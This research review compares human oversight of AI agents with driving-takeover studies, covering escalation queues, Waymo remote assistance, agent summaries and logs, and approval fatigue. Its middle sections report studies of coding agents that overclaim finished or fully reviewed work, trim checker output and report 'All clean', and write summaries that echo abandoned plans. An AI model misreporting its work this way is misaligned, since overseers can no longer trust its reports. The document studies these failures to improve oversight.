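Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the remaining difference, which is that an agent's set of possible actions is open. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) contrasts self-driving vehicles, which work within fixed programmed constraints, with language-model agents, which seem to have no discrete limit on the actions they can generate. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction between executing a policy and generating one. An automated trading system follows strategies that analysts have defined, while an agent works out its own course of action without needing a list of possible steps in advance.

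Mitchell and colleagues accept this and think it strengthens the case for applying automation research. If nobody can list everything an agent might do, testing can't cover it all, so a person has to judge its actions as they happen. That person then becomes the passive information processor Kaber and Endsley described. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise.

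Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that theories of supervisory control were developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth and fit AI agents only imperfectly. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approves each reply, she might as well not have the agent. If she reviews the overall pattern later, she may find harm only after it has happened. They want her to set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, and to inspect and revise them afterwards.

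This is a good objection to treating oversight as one long takeover experiment, but Baum and colleagues accept that attention fades during monitoring and rely on it in their argument. Their proposal also keeps the handback, because the conditions for escalation include uncertainty thresholds and triggered hand-offs. When one of these interrupts the research leader, she has to decide about correspondence she hasn't been following, and the evidence on people who are out of the loop becomes relevant again.

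*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out levels of autonomy for agents and cites the driving scale as a precedent. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) goes further and calls the correspondence structural. In both driving automation and AI agents, people set the bounds within which the machine may decide, and a crucial question is who must deal with a failure. Setting bounds works well for limits someone can write down, such as a ban on touching the payments database, but less well for a vague request, because an agent can respect every such limit and still build the wrong thing.

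Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, compared an older theory, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, with how developers supervise coding agents. Sheridan's account has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The researchers ended up with seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (saving guidance for reuse). Participants had seen Sheridan's stages before they started drawing, which may explain some of the resemblance between the two lists.

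Sheridan's "intervene" covers both revising the instructions and taking more direct control, whereas the new scheme makes repairs by hand a separate stage. Revising the instructions is very common. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and each time they left the task with the agent. A driver in a takeover experiment can't tell the car what it got wrong and ask it to try the junction again.

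## Does time pressure carry over to agent escalations?

A driver can't retry a junction, mainly because the car is still moving. That movement also sets the time budget, which Liang and colleagues describe as the time the car would take to reach the point its system can't handle if it kept its present speed and lane. Many experiments allow seven seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 214 metres. The driver has to act on whatever they can take in during that time, and people who watched clips of motorway traffic needed at least seven seconds to work out where the other cars were.

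Some takeover problems happen because the driver has so little time. A driver with five minutes to spare might do well. How much of the driving evidence applies to someone overseeing an AI agent therefore depends partly on whether they face a similar deadline.

### How much time is enough?

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve and then worsen as the time budget grows, following an inverted U. Drivers with too little time overreact and may crash. More time helps until they have enough to understand the road and respond. After that, extra seconds add little safety and make the takeover slow and irritating. A very early request can also look like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it. In a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) adds that this risk is greatest when the driver can't easily see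 the problem.

The rising side of the curve has better support than the falling side. Eight of the eleven studies the review compares recommended the longest time budget they tested, or a longer one, so they could hardly have shown that a budget was too long. One of the other three tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable. In a separate study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The inverted U is qualitative for now, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure it.

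No single budget suits every situation. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, and one study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130. Liang and colleagues would have the car set the budget each time by adding a margin, the takeover buffer, to the takeover time it predicts for that driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Across the published experiments, the calculated averages are 2.65 seconds for takeover time and 6.00 seconds for the buffer, so the buffer would make up most of the time between the alert and the limit. If the car expected a driver to need four seconds to take over and added a six-second buffer, it would sound the alert about 306 metres before the limit at 110 km/h. The car would have to predict the driver's takeover time before sounding the alert, from signs such as where the driver is looking and whether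 their hands are free.

This works only if the car can detect the limit in advance, as it can with roadworks or the end of a motorway. Liang excludes sudden hazards, such as an obstacle appearing in the lane, because the car then has to protect itself without waiting for anyone. According to the thesis, Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to take over on real roads.

### What changes when an agent pauses

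When an agent stops to ask a question, the problem usually doesn't get worse while it waits. The programmer's twelve failing tests won't change in the meantime, so the programmer can read the changed files, run the code and ask the agent what it tried, without the risk of a collision that a driver would face. The rising side of the inverted U hardly matters here, because the overseer can take as long as they need to understand the problem. Bainbridge thought people solved problems well under these conditions.

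The argument fails when the situation keeps changing while the agent waits. Suppose an agent is repairing a live payment system and stops for permission to restart a server. Customers can't pay until somebody answers. Waiting may do even more harm if the agent has stopped halfway through a change. People also tend to want the most control over this kind of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally lets Claude Code run without approving each step. When he works on production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, he goes back to checking every tool call by hand. The overseer may therefore have the most reason to read slowly when delay does the most harm.

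Other time limits are less obvious. An agent's login may expire while it waits, so it has to start again. A customer chatting with a support agent may give up before a human supervisor approves the refund. If a trading agent asks to buy shares and its overseer approves ten minutes later, the price may have moved so far that the overseer has in effect approved a different trade.

Other agents can also make a question out of date. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. If one session is waiting for an answer about a file and another rewrites that file, an answer that would have been right when the session asked may be wrong by the time someone replies.

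Even so, the harm from a delay in most of these cases builds up over minutes or hours, while a driver has seconds and missing the deadline can be fatal. Fast markets may come close to that time pressure, but most office work doesn't. Often the delay only wastes time. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. If it had stopped to ask a question at 10:05, he would have lost a night's work, but nobody would have been in danger.

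By the transfer test, the condition that creates time pressure in cars is missing from most coding sessions but present in some live operations. Where it is present, the mechanism is probably similar, because an overseer who must answer before understanding the problem has to guess.

### How a queue brings the pressure back

A person overseeing many agents can run short of time even if every agent waits for an answer. In an invented example, each agent escalates 1.5 times an hour and each answer takes the overseer three minutes on average. Ten agents produce 15 requests an hour, which take 45 minutes to answer. The overseer is busy 75% of the time, and the average request waits nine minutes. With twelve agents, the overseer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 27 minutes.

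| Agents | Requests per hour | Overseer busy | Mean wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 37.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 | 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 12 | 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 13 | 19.5 | 97.5% | 117 minutes |

With 14 agents there would be 63 minutes of questions in every hour, and the overseer would never catch up. The waits in the table come from the standard formula for a simple queue:

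W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here W is the mean wait, s is the mean time to answer a request, and ρ is the share of time the overseer is busy. ρ equals the number of agents times the requests each makes per hour times s in hours. The wait rises so steeply because requests arrive in bunches, and the overseer needs spare time to work through them. Going from ten agents to twelve cuts that spare time from 15 minutes an hour to six.

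The formula applies when one person answers requests in the order they arrive and nobody withdraws a request. Requests must arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Answer times must also vary in a particular way, with many short answers and a few long ones. If every answer took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long.

It also assumes that agents keep asking questions at the same rate while earlier ones are unanswered. That fits agents that set a question aside and work on something else. An agent that stops can't ask anything more until it has an answer, which keeps the queue short. If each agent asks 1.5 times per hour of work and stops after each question, the mean wait is only about 3.4 minutes with ten agents and five minutes with twelve, but on average two of the twelve are idle.

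An overseer can also shorten the queue by answering faster. In the 12-agent row of the table, cutting the average answer time from three minutes to two reduces the mean wait from 27 minutes to three. Overseers therefore have a strong incentive to hurry even without a deadline, and they would probably save that minute by checking less. Drivers do respond faster when they have less time, but this calculation doesn't show that overseers of agents do the same.

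### Robotaxis that stop and ask

Driverless taxis face less time pressure than the car on the motorway but more than the paused coding agent. A taxi that is uncertain what to do can slow down or stop and send a question to a remote worker. It is then much less likely to hit anything, but it may be blocking a traffic lane.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the largest such system in this evidence. Staff respond when a car requests information, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 cars each if every car was on the road. That ratio doesn't show how busy they are, because it leaves out how often the cars request information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on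 seven American companies, found that all seven, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often this happens.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when self-driving cars ask people for confirmation too often. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asked a person to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says this precaution dated from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

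Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator gives the fullest account. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

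Reports of the event often exaggerated the number of cars. Both the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put it at more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The filing gives 1,593 *stops* of two minutes or more, but only 829 of the fleet's cars were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. We therefore can't tell from the total how many cars were waiting for an answer, or for how long.

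The delays still did harm, mostly to people outside the cars. According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered the emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline for first responders. That figure doesn't measure how long the cars waited, but it shows that Waymo had too few people to answer the hotline as well as the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times.

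Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems broadly right, although the software determined how often the cars requested human help, and a request policy that is sensible for a single car can be unworkable when a whole fleet follows it.

The power cut also broke the simple formula's main assumption, that requests are independent, because one event had put out many traffic lights. The order of the answers mattered too. According to a post from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Agents that share a login service or a database could produce a similar surge. If the service fails and ten agents ask for help at once, even an idle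 overseer would need half an hour to answer them all at three minutes each. The average agent would wait 13.5 minutes and the last one 27.

However, ten agents with the same problem may need only one answer. Waymo can now apply this by marking a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces the number of requests. It also added an alert that warns staff when questions about dead signals suddenly increase. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not say by how many people.

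A quick answer can still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, one morning in January 2026. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

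The NTSB doesn't say how long the worker took or how many other requests were waiting, so its account doesn't show whether haste played a part. The car had no pressing need to move, but stopping didn't solve the problem, because it gave the worker time without ensuring that they saw what was in front of the car. The car also didn't reject the worker's bad advice, although Waymo had said its cars could.

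### Several agents, one person

Remote workers at Waymo answer narrow questions about a scene they can look at, but someone overseeing several coding agents has to remember what each was supposed to do and find out what it has done since. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 58% rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

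Of the survey's respondents, 83% said agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents (101 of 203) said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true if agents remove a lot of typing and leave a smaller amount of harder work. These ratings can't be converted into minutes, but another answer suggests that three minutes may be too short for anything beyond a simple approval. About 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so a careful overseer can't just accept the agent's report.

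Moving between agents also takes effort. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) lists frequent switching between prompting and reviewing, and more small decisions per task, among the signs of cognitive overload in software engineers. It also says that each further round of prompting adds to the switching and to mental fatigue. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed had to coordinate their parallel sessions as well as monitor them.

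Small delays in switching between tasks can greatly lengthen waits when the overseer is already busy. Suppose the overseer in the invented example needs an extra 30 seconds per request to remember what the agent was doing. With ten agents, the mean wait rises from nine minutes to 24.5. With twelve, each hour's requests take 63 minutes to answer, so the queue grows without limit. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the real figure surely varies with the task, but the calculation shows why a person who copes well with eight agents may not cope with twelve.

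Having agents ask less often is the obvious remedy, but it may not shorten waits if the remaining questions take much longer to answer. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. If ten agents each asked a ninth as often and answers still took three minutes, the overseer would be busy only about 8% of the time. But auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions, which removes routine approvals that are presumably quick to answer. The questions left for the overseer come after longer stretches of unseen work. If those took nine times as long to answer, the overseer would be as busy as before, and by the simple formula the average wait would rise from nine minutes to 81.

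## Can a person rebuild situation awareness from an agent's summaries and logs?

If an agent asks for help only after a long stretch of unseen work, its overseer first has to find out what happened. A driver taking over a car has less to find out, because they can see the state of the road by looking up and rarely need to know how the car got there. For example, whether the car can safely move left now doesn't depend on which lane it was in two kilometres ago.

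The programmer who takes over the invoicing code does need the history. If the agent tried the obvious repair and undid it because it corrupted old invoices, the current files show no sign of the attempt, so the programmer may well try it again. To continue the job, the programmer has to work out, almost entirely from text, what the agent did, what failed, what the agent assumed, and what state the code is in now.

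Pilots are in a somewhat similar position because they infer much of an aircraft's state from instruments, and Air France 447 shows how badly that can fail. But an autopilot doesn't compose the instrument readings. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has assumed a display that somebody designed. An agent's summary comes from the same model whose work the overseer has to judge.

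### What text supplies at each level of awareness

An agent's log gives the overseer plenty to perceive because it lists each command and its result, often in more detail than people want. However, the log is a record of the past, and the present may differ. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use an agent that works in a web browser. One participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the basket, when the basket held only two.

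A log also can't show what the agent never looked at, so an overseer may read about all forty files the agent opened without realising that it should have opened another.

The agent's explanations can help with comprehension, but the overseer may adopt the agent's interpretation instead of forming their own. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 339 claims that users had challenged and that the agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In one case, an audio feature was silent, and an earlier assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent's final report stated this possibility as fact, although no test had isolated the component, so anyone who believed the report would have started the repair there.

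Projection probably suffers most, because it depends on conditions and assumptions that are often missing from the text. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung. In about a fifth of the 339 claims, an agent promised that something would work under a condition that the code didn't handle.

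An agent's assumptions are just as easy to miss, because an answer based on an estimate looks the same as one based on a real figure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

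### Five records of the same work

An overseer may have five kinds of record to read, and they suit different purposes.

| Record | What it is good for | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Learning the claimed result quickly | Most actions, failed attempts, the conditions of any test |
| Plan | Seeing the intended approach | Whatever changed after the agent wrote it |
| Reasoning trace | Finding doubts and rejected options | Possibly the real basis for an action |
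| Action log | Checking whether the agent did something | Why it did it, and which steps mattered |
| Changed files or records | Establishing the current state | Abandoned attempts and effects elsewhere |

An agent's plan is tempting to rely on because it is short. The 17 developers interviewed in 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) relied heavily on the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data suggest that plans are often not faithful. In 2,646 coding sessions with both a plan and a log, agents on average never carried out 28% of the steps they had planned, so someone who reads only the plan will be wrong about what happened. The changes may well have been sensible, since developers were no more likely to correct the code after larger departures from the plan.

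Reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before it acts, can't be relied on to reveal its assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that the traces don't always reflect what drove an agent's actions. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined contained any reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters long.

The action log is the best evidence of what an agent did, because the software around the agent records each tool call as it happens. But the agent can still affect what the log contains. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line of output showing how many files were checked and that the tool had applied no fixes. The log therefore showed that the check had run, but not whether the code had passed. The agent reported "All clean," and a later check found a formatting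 error.

Changed files show what the code is now, but not whether it does what the user wanted. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often relied on tests to check that. Tests can miss the problem, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* by making 500 small changes that caused programs to depart from their documentation while still passing the existing tests. One such change might make a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should accept only exact matches. The researchers made these changes on purpose, so the number doesn't show how often agents do this.

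An agent can also produce good files through a poor process. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which 10.7% of successful runs had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing checks. That may not matter to someone who only needs the result, but someone who has to continue the work needs to know which parts the agent got right by luck.

### Why a summary can mislead

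Summaries have to omit most of an agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average message referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims. Because each claim could match only one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log.

They also had a language model reconstruct the log from the final message alone, as a list of action types such as reading, writing and running commands. The score combined how much of the log it recovered with how much of its list was right, and the median was 0.14 out of 1. That sounds dreadful, but a perfectly accurate list of four actions, scored against a log of 59, would get only about 0.13:

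score = 2 × correct items / (items listed + items in the log) = 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

Both results therefore mainly reflect how short the summaries are. What the summaries include is more revealing, because a person taking over unfinished work particularly needs to know what the agent didn't do, and only 5% of the claims were about that. About a third were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass".

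When an agent had followed its plan, the order of work implied by its report also tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The measure is crude, because it sorts everything into six types of action and most reports contain few claims, but the pattern held after the researchers allowed for length. An overseer who finds that the summary agrees with the plan may therefore be reassured without good reason.

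Establishing how many claims are false is harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge this, but its judgments agreed poorly with hand coding, and they drew no conclusion from the result. Yang and colleagues had one researcher annotate the claims in 435 work reports and another verify the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

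Baumann and colleagues found serious overselling in 1.8% of sessions, using the same collection of logs that developers chose to publish. That figure is compatible with Yang and colleagues' 37% if most of the faults are small, since the 37% would include a report that got a number wrong but described the work correctly.

Some of these errors have the same cause as the failure itself. In Yang and colleagues' main example, a program couldn't find certain database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The repair and the report both relied on the false assumption that the routine worked. A longer summary would probably have repeated the mistake. The user discovered the problem by restarting the server. Other reports, however, conceal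 failures that the agent had already encountered.

Incomplete work is a particular problem because an agent's summary may not disclose it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models jobs such as auditing a billing service for security problems. Each job required the agent to review a set of files small enough to fit in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as reading it. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap.

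Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to keep looking. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

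A second model can catch many false claims if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to look for them. Such a checker would make a summary safer to rely on, but it wouldn't add information the summary leaves out.

### What people do with the records

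Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, few of whom watched their agents work. Most checked the result afterwards, partly by skimming. One spent a long time trying to change a font size because the agent had written the code and the developer wasn't familiar with it. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

Reading everything isn't always enough either. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature they had recently shipped in Go and thought the lines "looked legit", but they didn't know the programming language well enough to judge the code. These findings come from interviews with a small group, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and catching up on three hours of work would presumably be harder.

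Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people spot an agent's mistakes. In one of their studies, 12 people looked at an agent's finished web searches and judged whether its answers were right. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

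The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, linked it to the full trace, and compared it with the ordinary display. Another 12 people judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

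These studies had so few participants that their effect estimates are imprecise. The combination is still worrying, because an overseer who feels well informed has less reason to look further. The agent had also finished its task in these studies, so participants only had to judge its answer. The studies therefore didn't measure how well people can continue an agent's work, which is the hardest part of a full handback.

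### Finding where it went wrong

Someone who takes over a failed task often has to find the first serious mistake, because fixing a later symptom leaves the cause in place. Most measurements of how well this can be done from logs tested language models, not people.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. A method has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. One method gives a model the log one step at a time and stops at the first error the model detects. Another has the model pick the half of the log that seems to contain the error, then repeats the process on that half. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

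Those results are from 2025, and today's models may do better. The benchmark also assumes that each failure has one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. Three experts independently annotated 289 logs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame an agent for not searching the web first, while another might think that writing code first was a good approach. Language models did much better than earlier work had suggested when the researchers accepted several plausible answers.

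If experts with the whole log and no deadline can't agree on where a task went wrong, a handback summary that presents one cause as certain may leave out reasonable alternatives. More complete records do help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in locating failures when a method sees the full trace, including each agent's inputs, instead of only the outputs. The figure comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), whose benchmark again tests automated methods.

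### Interrupted programmers and hospital shifts

Driving experiments provide little evidence about catching up through text, but programmers were doing it long before agents existed. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers to see how they returned to their own work after an interruption. When programmers had stopped in the middle of editing code, they resumed editing within a minute only about 10% of the time. Most first looked at other parts of the program to remember what they had been doing.

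Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton (2002) proposed a theory of why resuming an interrupted task takes effort. In their account, a goal's activation in memory fades while a person does something else. To resume, the person has to raise that activation above that of whatever goal has since taken its place. Cues such as a half-finished line of code or a note about the next step help if the person linked them to the goal before leaving it. The theory implies that a moment to prepare before an interruption should make it easier to return, and later experiments by Trafton and colleagues supported this.

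The theory applies to only part of an overseer's problem. A programmer who comes back to an agent can recall the goal behind the original request. But the agent formed its intermediate goals while the programmer was away, so the programmer has no memory of them for a cue to revive. Understanding an agent's unfinished work is therefore probably harder than resuming one's own, which already took the programmers in Parnin and Rugaber's study more than a minute.

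A hospital shift change is closer to an agent's escalation, because one person takes over work that another has been doing. I-PASS, a method for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor must restate the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

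Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff format. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, while spoken handoffs took about as long as before. This is good evidence that a structured handoff can help, but the study had no control group, and the hospitals introduced training and supervision along with the format. Copying only the I-PASS headings into an agent's final message might therefore achieve much less.

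Language models can write such notes, with mixed results. Vince Hartman and colleagues (2024) generated handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. The generated notes scored higher than doctors' notes on automatic measures of how closely the text matched the patient's record. But doctors who read the notes preferred the human-written ones, rating them 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the generated ones 4.0. The gap in safety ratings was similar.

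That model was summarising other people's work, so it had no actions of its own to misreport. The doctor receiving the note could also examine the patient and had the training to understand the findings. Many people who take over from an agent lack such training. However, the agent remains available after the handover, unlike a doctor whose shift has ended, so its overseer can keep asking it questions.

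### A three-hour bug hunt

Consider an invented case. A dental clinic's website sometimes gives two patients the same appointment. The clinic's developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it, then goes into meetings. Three hours later, the agent gives up and leaves this note:

> I investigated the double-booking problem thoroughly and traced it to simultaneous requests. I added a lock that makes booking much more robust, and all tests pass. Some double bookings may still occur in rare cases, so I recommend further investigation.

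The note is nearly useless to the developer, even though each sentence is defensible. The developer can't tell from it that double bookings occurred again after the change, or that none of the tests tries to make two bookings at once. The cause is presented as if it were certain. "Further investigation" is so vague that it could include repeating what the agent has already tried.

A better note would be longer and less reassuring:

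> I haven't fixed the double bookings, which still occur on the test server. The new script double_book.py sends 200 pairs of simultaneous requests. Before any change, 11 pairs produced a double booking. After I added a lock around the code that creates appointments, 3 did. The existing tests pass, but none of them covers simultaneous requests. Simultaneous requests probably cause most of the fault, but I haven't proven it. All 3 remaining cases involved moving an existing appointment, and that code doesn't use the lock. I also tried stricter database settings, which gave 10 double bookings, and switching off the cache, which gave 11, so I reversed both changes. The current changes are in two files on the branch booking-lock, and nothing is live. The test database still contains bookings from the script. I'm assuming the live fault has the same cause as the one on the test server, but I had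 no live logs to check. The next step is to extend the lock to moved appointments and run the script again. Do receptionists book through the website or through another program?

The second note takes about a minute to read. It separates what the agent observed from what it inferred, and it includes the dead ends, which are hard to recover from the files. It also follows a suggestion from Yang and colleagues to list with each claim the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and whatever remains unverified. They call this a design proposal and haven't tested whether it improves people's decisions.

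The developer still has to check the note, because a false one could have the same layout. They should first check that the branch contains the changes described and nothing else, then find the four runs of the script in the log and confirm the counts. They should also check for themselves that the cache is back on, since the log may show the command to restore it without showing that it worked.

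Running the script again is worthwhile even if the log matches the note, because the fault is intermittent and the count will vary between runs. If the lock had no effect, a gap as wide as the one between 11 and 3 would still appear by chance about one time in 20. The pattern in the three remaining cases is even weaker evidence, enough to suggest where to look next but not to establish a second cause.

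The assumption about the live site needs the most attention, and the agent's records cannot confirm it. If the receptionists use another program that writes appointments straight to the database, the website's lock would not stop them from booking a slot that a patient has just taken. Patients could then be double-booked even if every measurement in the note is accurate. The developer can find out in five minutes by asking at the front desk whether the receptionists use such a program.

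## Does attention lapse when people approve an agent's actions?

The clinic's developer had one long note to check after three hours. An overseer who approves each action instead gets a stream of short requests, nearly all harmless, and may approve the one harmful request along with the rest. This is usually called approval fatigue, which happens when people see so many requests that they stop looking at them closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider it a core vulnerability.

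Automation research describes several ways attention can fail, and some of them can affect people even when they are rested.

### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites many studies that found that the longer people watch for rare and unpredictable signals, the worse they become at telling them from everything else. This decline in vigilance does not depend on trust in a machine, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention is an example of it.

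Permission prompts only partly create this condition. The agent waits for an answer, so the overseer doesn't have to watch for new prompts, but they still have to spot the dangerous ones in a long series, which are rare and unpredictable.

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports a similar pattern among doctors who use decision-support software, who are least likely to catch its errors when the software has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending.

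Coding agents fit this description well, since most of their requests are harmless and people often do other work while the agent runs. Unlike the decline of vigilance, complacency can affect someone who has just sat down. It is also partly reasonable, because checking a reliable system less often saves time. It becomes a mistake when people check too little given the harm a bad action could cause.

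Automation bias is a tendency to give a system's advice more weight than it deserves. People may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because the system raised no alarm. A permission prompt amounts to a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action it is asking to carry out. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias. That may be asking too much, because the 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

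### Why a prompt is unlike a takeover request

Takeover requests in cars are rare and usually require the driver to act, whereas permission prompts are common and usually appear when nothing is wrong. Overseeing an agent can also keep a person busier than passively watching a quiet road. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

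Browser security warnings are a closer comparison. People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation depends on repetition, while vigilance declines with time on the task. Approval prompts look alike and nearly always have the same right answer, so habituation probably matters more for an overseer than the loss of vigilance in someone with nothing to do.

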